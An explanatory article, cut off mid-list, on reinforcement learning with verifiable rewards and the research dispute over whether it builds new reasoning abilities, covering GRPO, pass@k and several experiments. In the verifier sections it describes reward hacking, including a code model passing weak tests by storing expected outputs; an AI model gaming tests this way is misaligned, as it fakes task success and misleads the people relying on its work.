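# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and the dispute over whether it creates new reasoning abilities

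## What RLVR is and how it trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the training makes it more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. Developers use RLVR to produce reasoning models, which write out lengthy working before they answer. This training sharply raises scores on hard mathematics and coding tests. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes the model use its existing abilities more reliably.

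A language model begins as a base model, which is trained on an enormous amount of text only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This stage is called pretraining. A base model does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that it may continue one quiz question with another, because quiz questions come in lists. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make the model useful, including RLVR. The starting model is the model just before RLVR, which may be a base model or one that has already gone through other post-training.

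### A program in place of a learned judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older form of reinforcement learning for language models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes its three stages. Developers first train the model on good example answers. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

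The reward model is the weak point, since it only approximates human judgment. A language model under training can drift toward answers that exploit its errors, a failure known as reward hacking. RLVR keeps the reinforcement learning and replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the result. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of adding up the primes below 20: the verifier extracts the final number from the response and awards 1 if it equals 77. For code, the verifier runs the submitted function on test inputs and compares the outputs with known ones. No such check exists for a request to explain opportunity cost, so RLHF and its relatives remain in use. In Lambert, in *Lecture 5*|

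, the clean split between the two methods is a teaching device, and real training runs usually mix several kinds of reward.

### The name and the spread of the method

The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in November 2024. The recipe applied RLVR as the last stage, after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, to models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The RLVR stage used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit. The gains were modest by later standards. On the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, RLVR raised the MATH score from 59.9% to 67.3% and the GSM8K score from 94.2% to 95.5%.

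Lambert recalls that the team first meant to call the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". The final name fits more cases, because a program can test code or a formatting constraint even when many answers are correct.

Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods. STaR (2022), TRICE (2023) and Quiet-STaR (2024) used known answers to improve a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. VinePPO (2024) trained models on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, and other groups had trained models using the results of running the code the models wrote. Tülu 3 added several kinds of checkable task to the training of a general-purpose model.

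OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, had shown what large-scale training of this kind could do, but OpenAI published few details. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method and released a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and it more often rechecked its work or tried another approach. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek put the main R1 model through further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly with learned reward models.

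Other developers soon adopted the method. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by writers of the International AI Safety Report, states that all major general-purpose models now undergo reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes its models' reasoning to reinforcement learning, but its training section does not specify the rewards. Developers of open models are more explicit. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists RLVR across many environments among the training stages of a 550-billion-parameter model. *MInTRL* (2026) cites work that extends RLVR from single questions to agents, which are models that use tools over many steps and receive a reward for the outcome of the task.

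### What the training maximises

A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the model during training. Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the rollout, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, produces $y$ when given $x$. The objective in Tülu 3 is then

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big],$$

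averaged over the training problems. The verifier supplies $v(x,y)$, which is a fixed positive number for a correct rollout and 0 for any other. Lambert and colleagues set that number to 10; many later papers use 1. The first term is therefore the model's success rate, up to a constant.

The second term penalizes drift from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a frozen copy of the starting model. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own rollouts. It equals zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The main reason for the penalty is that greater drift usually went with a lower average score across the whole test suite in the Tülu 3 experiments.

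Developers have since relaxed this penalty. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured drift from a recent version of the model. Lambert reports that developers usually set $\beta$ to zero for single-turn mathematics, and that some have restored the penalty to stabilise long agentic runs.

### One step of GRPO

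Different algorithms can optimize this objective. Tülu 3 used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward and compares each attempt's reward with that estimate. The second network is typically about as large as the language model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources because it replaces the second network's estimate with the average reward of several rollouts on the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* still used a learned reward model to score the rollouts; for R1-Zero, DeepSeek combined GRPO with rule-based checks.

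For each problem, a GRPO step runs as follows:

1. Sample a group of $G$ rollouts from the current model. DeepSeek used 16.
2. Run the verifier on each rollout to get rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. Compute the advantage of each rollout, $A_i=\dfrac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Change the parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative one less probable.

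The last step has a brake. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of rollout $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

minus the drift penalty where there is one. For a correct rollout, the incentive disappears once $\rho_i$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$; for a wrong one, it disappears once $\rho_i$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. A single batch therefore has limited power to reshape the model.

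Suppose that 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, and that correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. If only 1 of the 8 were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so each correct rollout has a stronger effect on the update when correct rollouts are rarer.

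Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so if a correct rollout contains a mistake that the model later corrects, the update reinforces both the mistake and the correction. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) identifies this as a limit of the signal, which indicates whether an attempt succeeded but not where it went wrong.

If all 8 rollouts are wrong, every reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so every numerator $r_i-\text{mean}(r)$ is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A separate reward for correct formatting, which DeepSeek used, can still distinguish the rollouts, but it trains only layout. The advantages are also 0 when every rollout is correct, because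 every reward again equals the mean. Some developers discard both kinds of group and sample replacements, and many select problems in advance that the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time, according to Lambert.

A problem's difficulty therefore determines how often it contributes to training. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain a correct one. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, 0.16% of groups will.

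Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token, so the model can learn from a written solution even when all its own attempts at the problem fail. When a stronger model wrote the answers, the procedure is called distillation. DeepSeek used it to pass R1's style of reasoning to smaller models. RLVR instead trains a model on text it produced itself, and much of the dispute is about how much a model can improve this way.

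### What a verifier leaves unchecked

A mathematics verifier checks only the final answer. A rollout that reaches the right answer through a lucky guess, or through two errors that cancel, gets the same reward as a sound derivation. DeepSeek deliberately placed no constraint on the content of R1-Zero's reasoning so that the model could find its own methods.

A code verifier is harder to satisfy by luck, but it checks only the cases in its tests. Lambert gives the example of testing a Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that stored the outputs for those inputs and failed on every other input would earn full reward. Replacing the learned judge with a verifier removes one target for reward hacking, but a model can still exploit weak tests.

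### Counting success over many attempts

Ordinary test scores measure a model's accuracy on a single attempt, so they do not distinguish problems the model rarely solves from problems it never solves. Because the dispute depends on this distinction, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the measure from research on code generation and used it with a large $k$ to estimate a model's reasoning boundary, the set of problems it can solve within $k$ attempts.

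Drawing exactly $k$ attempts per problem gives a noisy figure. The standard remedy is to draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts from the $n$ that contain no correct attempt. With 4 attempts, 1 of them correct, and $k=2$, there are 6 possible pairs and 3 of them miss the correct attempt, so the estimate is 0.5. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions approaches the true value.

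When $k$ is large, pass@k can be high even if the model rarely solves the problem on a single attempt. If a model solves a problem with probability 1% on each attempt, the chance that 256 independent attempts all fail is $0.99^{256}\approx0.08$, so its pass@256 is about 92%. Training that raised its single-attempt accuracy from 1% to 60% would add 59 points to pass@1 but only about 8 points to pass@256.

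Guessing inflates pass@k on mathematics problems, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, and the effect grows with $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. A high pass@k on such a test shows that the model produced correct answers, but someone has to read the reasoning to learn whether it solved the problems.

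According to the elicitation view, RLVR only makes the starting model's existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues defend this view with pass@k comparisons. According to the new-ability view, RLVR can build problem-solving procedures that the starting model did not have in usable form, even for problems where all its sampled attempts fail.

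## The case that RLVR only brings out existing abilities

If RLVR gives a model new abilities, the trained model should solve some problems that the starting model cannot solve, no matter how many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues looked for such problems and found very few. Their paper won a Best Paper Runner-up award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and is still the main evidence for the elicitation view.

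### Testing models before and after training

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. The base models were mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that ran GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only correct answers. The tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and each model had 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger test sets and 1,024 on the smaller ones.

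Both models in a pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples. Researchers often give a base model a few worked examples so that it answers in the right format, but the examples might also improve its reasoning. Without them, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text, but they still solved hard problems when they had enough attempts.

On a single attempt, the trained models did better than the starting models on every mathematics benchmark, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. Two other trained models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, initially led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 but also lost their lead as $k$ grew.

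The same pattern appeared in code and visual mathematics problems, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned. Guessing is unlikely to explain the code results, and the researchers removed multiple-choice questions from the visual tests to limit guessing there.

### How the curves cross

It may seem odd that a model can improve on average and yet solve fewer problems. Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves the first on 30% of its attempts and the second on 2%. After training, the model solves the first on 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. If attempts are independent, a problem with success rate $p$ has a pass@k of $1-(1-p)^k$, and the score on the test is the average over the two problems:

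| Attempts ($k$) | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 32 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is almost certain to solve the first problem within a few attempts, but further attempts do not help it solve the second. The starting model rarely solves the second problem, but its chance of solving it at least once grows with each attempt, so it moves ahead of the trained model at seven attempts.

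Training could unintentionally make the model stop solving the second problem. At a 2% success rate, about 85% of groups of 8 rollouts contain no correct attempt, so they give no training signal. Training on the first problem also strengthens whatever approach works there. If the second problem needs a different approach, that approach may become too rare to appear in the rollouts.

Measured success rates fit the view that RLVR only brings out existing abilities. After RLVR, there were more Minerva problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved on nearly every attempt, and fewer that it solved 10% or 20% of the time. But there were also more problems that it never solved.

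### The problems solved before and after

Pass@k curves give only totals, so a trained model could solve some new problems while failing a larger number that the starting model solved. Yue and colleagues therefore listed the problems that each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. On about 50 problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. In the conference version of the paper, Yue and colleagues report that 0.0% of problems in AIME 2024 and 1.0% in MATH500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, were solved only after training.

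Whether an ability looks new depends partly on how many attempts the starting model gets. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported four AIME 2024 problems that their model solved after reinforcement learning but that its starting model failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model further, it solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. They published a correct chain of thought for each.

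In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise report that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts. They conclude that common RLVR methods mostly sharpen solutions the models already had. The base models' high solve rate also means that these two tests leave little room for a trained model to show a wider reasoning boundary, even if it has one.

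### Whether the starting models were reasoning or guessing

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. At least one correct answer had valid reasoning for 24 of the starting model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

For AIME 2024, they removed problems that the model occasionally answered correctly without any reasoning, which left 18. The starting model solved 7 of these on fewer than 5% of its attempts. One of the 7 was ambiguous because the response skipped steps, and 5 of the other 6 included valid reasoning. For the trained model, it was 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they come from the problems where luck was most likely to explain a correct answer. They suggest that guessing accounts for some of the starting models' successes, but not most.

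Solving the same problems does not prove that the two models solve them in the same way. To examine this, Yue and colleagues measured how well the starting model predicted the trained model's text. They used perplexity, which for a response $Y$ of $T$ tokens to a problem $x$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(Y|x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\,|\,x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, while a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the starting model, in the same range as the starting model's own most likely responses. The researchers concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths already lay within the starting model's distribution.

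That conclusion is broad for a test of two AIME problems with 16 responses per model to each. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so it can hide an unlikely but decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token response becomes 10,000 times less likely, the whole response also becomes 10,000 times less likely, but its perplexity rises by less than 1%. The overlap between the lists of solved problems is stronger evidence.

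### Other algorithms, longer training and distillation

To test whether the narrowing came from one particular algorithm, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and tested it on 821 others. The starting model scored 10.2% at pass@1 and 69.1% at pass@256. The trained models scored between 23.8% and 28.1% at pass@1 and between 67.0% and 69.7% at pass@256. With every algorithm, the share of problems the trained model solved in one attempt was more than 40 points below the share the starting model solved within 256 attempts.

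These runs also show that coverage does not always fall. On MATH500, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Three of the six also matched or slightly exceeded the starting model on the Omni-MATH test problems. At this stage of training, the results are more consistent with no expansion of coverage than with a contraction.

Contraction became clearer as training went on:

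| GRPO training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, while pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than 4 points. Much of the later improvement was therefore specific to the training problems.

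The researchers tried several remedies. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly at large $k$. Adding a KL penalty made pass@128 much worse. RLVR makes a model's responses less varied, so they also raised the trained model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until its output was as varied as the starting model's. This recovered only part of the lost coverage.

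Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5-Math model on reasoning text from R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above its base model's at every $k$, including the largest. This shows that pass@k can detect a wider reasoning boundary. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the distilled model also learned from a much stronger model's text.

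### Why the starting model might set a limit

In other settings, reinforcement learning has produced new strategies, as when programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch and surpassed human players. Yue and colleagues point to two differences between those programs and RLVR. First, there are far more possible texts than possible Go games, so a language model could not find correct solutions by trying tokens at random. RLVR works only because pretraining already makes sensible text likely. Second, pretraining also keeps the search close to familiar text, and attempts that stray far from it are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

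Yue and colleagues roughly estimate on their project page that reinforcement learning might find a correct answer with millions of samples if the starting model has a 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, it is extremely unlikely to find one. The elicitation view therefore requires only that new solutions be so improbable for the starting model that training never samples one to reward, not that they be impossible.

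Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods. They do not rule out that reinforcement learning could take a model beyond its starting abilities, and they say that larger models and more training data could change the outcome. Their main experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, often with narrow training sets. A test on Magistral-Medium, a much more capable reasoning model, showed the same pattern, but Yue and colleagues describe it as preliminary.

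### An experiment with known methods

Nobody knows exactly which methods a model learned from its pretraining text, so it is hard to tell whether a method that appears after RLVR is new. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, avoided much of this difficulty by choosing which methods to teach the model. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to do arithmetic in a finite field of 11 elements, where numbers wrap around after 10, so that $7+5=1$. In each problem, they also replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, which made it harder for the model to rely on arithmetic it already knew.

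There were two types of problem. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a number and a list of operations and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the operations and the result and has to find the original number. Either type can be solved with a forward method, which works through the operations in order, or a backward method, which starts at the end and undoes them. The forward method is easier for evaluation and the backward method is easier for inversion. For example, suppose that adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3. The backward method computes $3-1=2$ and then $2-3=-1$, which is 10 in this arithmetic, while the forward method has to build the equation $x+4=3$ and solve it.

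The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on worked examples with 2 to 5 operations. One version saw only forward solutions, one only backward solutions, and one a random mixture. All three reached about 80% accuracy on problems of that length. The researchers then trained them with GRPO on problems with 6 to 9 operations, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on these longer problems before and after GRPO:

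| Worked examples | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Mixed | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

Only the mixed version reached 95% accuracy overall. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to use the forward method for evaluation and the backward method for inversion. The other two versions never found the method they had not seen. They scored about 11% on problems unsuited to the method they knew, close to the 9% expected from guessing among 11 symbols, so many of the rewarded attempts there were probably lucky and taught the model little.

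RLVR also improved how well the model applied a method, not only which one it chose. The backward-only version's accuracy rose from 39% to 96% on inversion problems longer than any of its worked examples. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy improvement and found that it required hard training problems. When they ran GRPO on problems with 2 to 5 operations instead, the same version's accuracy on the longer inversion problems fell to 26%. The improvement fits the elicitation view, since the model already had the method and sometimes applied it correctly, but only if "reliability" includes using a known method on longer problems.

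A further experiment tested composition, using problems in which the answer to one part feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts when the worked examples included two-part chains, but not when they included none, even though the model could solve the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned to compose known skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' own result comes from a very small model, one artificial task and three training runs per condition.

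### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must draw on something the model already had. The researchers point to its habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time and responses without code 28.0%. Training raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. The researchers attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which can favor behavior that is already common.

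The effect mostly did not appear in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and the OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards. The Qwen result therefore shows how much RLVR can draw out of one model family, but it cannot explain improvements that depend on a correct reward. Part of the Qwen result may not involve reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination (test problems in the pretraining data), and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorized answers. Leaked answers could also have inflated the Qwen starting models' scores in the pass@k comparisons, although those comparisons gave the same pattern for Llama.

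### Looking inside a model during training

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) conclude that RLVR changed a model's output but not its internal representation of errors. They inserted arithmetic mistakes into solutions by OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal states at 13 points during RLVR. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for one type of mistake, with no clear trend over training, and results for two other types were similarly flat. Another probe distinguished early from late versions of the model with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but was near chance at the reasoning steps.

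However, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little change to explain. The first version they examined had already had 200 steps of RLVR, so they could not see any earlier change. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues' findings suggest it should fall, but the rise amounts to about three problems in a sample of 128. The probes show only that information about mistakes was present, and a model could learn to use that information better without any change in the probes' scores.

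## The case that RLVR builds new abilities

The pass@k comparisons mostly used problems that the starting models could already solve with enough attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that this explains at least part of the result. Training on such problems rewards skills the model already has, so it creates little pressure to form new ones. An average over easy and hard problems can also hide a gain on the hard ones.

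Supporters of the view that RLVR builds new abilities therefore prefer invented tasks. With these tasks, researchers choose what the model learns before RLVR and can check what it cannot yet do, as in the finite-field experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that transform text and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated characters, and func_15 puts brackets around each character. A one-function problem might be to find the output of func_16("aab"), which is "ab". A two-function problem might be to find the output of func_15(func_16("aab")), which is "«a»«b»".

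Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved one-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set of about 116,000 examples, so it had to learn what each name meant. They then applied RLVR with the definitions hidden and rewarded only correct outputs. The RLVR problems combined functions from one part of the list, and the test problems used functions from the other part. The model had therefore learned each test function but had no RLVR practice in combining it with others.

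The researchers compared RLVR on single functions with RLVR on pairs:

| Functions in the test problem | RLVR on single functions | RLVR on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 25% | 64% |
| 3 | near 0% | 27% |
| 4 | near 0% | about 15% |

Training the model on pairs of functions also improved its accuracy on chains of three and four functions, which were not in its training data. When it was trained only on single functions, its accuracy on those rose to about 90%, but its accuracy on combinations barely improved.

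This may explain some negative results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required two of those skills together. Yuan and colleagues note that the training contained no problems that rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no gain from rewarding combinations unless the model had already seen some worked examples of them.

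To test whether the problems alone explained the improvement, Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs. In this method, the model attempts each problem, a program discards the wrong attempts, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the correct ones. They repeated this cycle several times, using new attempts from the latest model in each round. Accuracy reached only 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three.

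The pass@k curves also differed from those of Yue and colleagues. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model still caught up as the number of attempts grew. But on chains of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this, because the answer must match an exact string.

The skill also helped on a different task. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 to make 99. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on basic Countdown problems and single string functions, and it solved about 17% of three-number problems. RLVR on string problems that included pairs of functions raised this to 35%, although the RLVR training included no Countdown problems. RLVR on single string functions raised it only to about 20%.

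RLVR on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made on chains of three. Before RLVR, more than half of its responses ignored the combination, for instance by working out only one function. After RLVR, this error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures came from applying an individual function incorrectly.

However, that change could also mean that RLVR partly restored an ability that the first stage of training, fine-tuning, had suppressed. Llama had presumably seen a lot of code with nested functions during pretraining. The fine-tuning then used only one-function problems, so it may have taught the model to treat every problem as a single function. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) makes the related criticism that, with a large pretrained model, it is hard to distinguish learning to combine skills from strengthening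 a pattern that pretraining already supports. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented tasks may not capture the complexity of real reasoning.

### A puzzle family the model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems on which the starting model failed completely. Their collection of programming tasks, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the strip of colored tape each one carries. The factory can read and remove the color at the front of the tape or add a color at the end. The game was visual, so the researchers invented a text language to describe factories and wrote new puzzles.

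The main experiment used a puzzle family called HAS, in which the factory must accept any tape that contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. A program tested each proposed factory on a set of tapes. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress because it had no successful rollouts to reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began with a warm-up that rewarded each factory for the share of test tapes it handled correctly. They then returned to the usual reward, which required a factory to pass every test. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 steps, after which the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

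The researchers call this jump grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period with little visible progress. They found similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model and on other tasks. Reusing successful attempts in later batches made the jump come earlier, which suggests that it was delayed mainly because successes were rare.

The researchers published one attempt from before training and one from after, both for the sequence blue-red-red-red. The plan in the earlier attempt was to track how much of the sequence had appeared so far. But its factory rejected a tape as soon as one color did not fit, so it would have rejected red-blue-red-red-red, which contains the sequence. The program also left out keywords that the puzzle language requires. The later attempt used the language correctly and, after a mismatch, returned to the right earlier point in the search. In this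 example, the starting model produced a sound approach but could not turn it into a working program.

Failing all 128 attempts at a puzzle does not prove that success was impossible. If the true success rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 28% chance of failing all 12,800 attempts across the 100 test puzzles. But successes were at least too rare for ordinary GRPO to learn from.

### Whether partial credit gave the solution away

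Training failed without the warm-up. Partial credit shows how close a factory is to passing, which the usual reward does not, so one could argue that this extra information, rather than RLVR, produced the new ability.

But partial credit alone was not enough. When Sun and colleagues used it throughout training, progress stopped after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of attempts passed every test. Reliable solutions appeared only after they went back to the all-or-nothing reward. The partial-credit warm-up seems to have made complete solutions just common enough to learn from. Each step used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.01% would give one success about every 13 steps on average.

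Practice on related puzzles could also replace partial credit on HAS, as long as those puzzles had a similar structure. In another experiment, the model trained first on basic puzzles, then on puzzles about matching patterns, and finally on HAS, which it mastered almost completely. When the middle stage instead used puzzles about comparing binary numbers, which were about as difficult, the model made little progress on HAS.

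The recipe failed on a harder Manufactoria family, PREPEND, in which the factory must add colors to the front of the tape. Partial credit rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Partial credit is easier to provide for code, which can pass some tests and fail others, than for mathematics, where grading intermediate steps takes a lot of work.

Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills transfer, using problems that require writing a program to predict the path of a bouncing object. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six basic types of problem, such as a rotating container or an added force of gravity. The model could already solve some of these, so they used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. After training, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two types in ways it had not practiced, compared with almost none before. Performance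 fell from 50–75% on the easy level to single digits on the hard level.

Success remained near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution. In these problems, special starting conditions made the object repeat its path exactly, and the solver had to notice this pattern. Sun and colleagues suggest that the combined problems were easier because a program can join two pieces of simulation code without a new idea. On this evidence, RLVR can extend and combine methods, but it did not lead the model to a different kind.

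### Shortcuts built from simple rules

Abdulsalam and colleagues went further and trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything in its pretraining data. The data came from an invented grammar of 20 letters, where each letter has one to three replacement strings. An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction does the reverse. For example, if *t* can become *ka* and *k* can become *csj*, then *t* expands to *ka* and then to *csja*. They pretrained the model on random sequences of these moves, one at a time, with no goal.

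In each RLVR problem, the model had to contract a long string to a given target letter. It earned a reward of 1 if it wrote its steps in the right format and ended with the target letter, and 0 otherwise.

Each solution could be no longer than 256 tokens. Problems at the first difficulty level fit within this limit using one contraction at a time, but problems at higher levels did not. To solve them, the model had to combine several contractions into one step, which it could do in two ways:

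- A macro contraction combines moves that depend on each other. For example, it turns *csja* directly into *t*, without writing *ka* in between.
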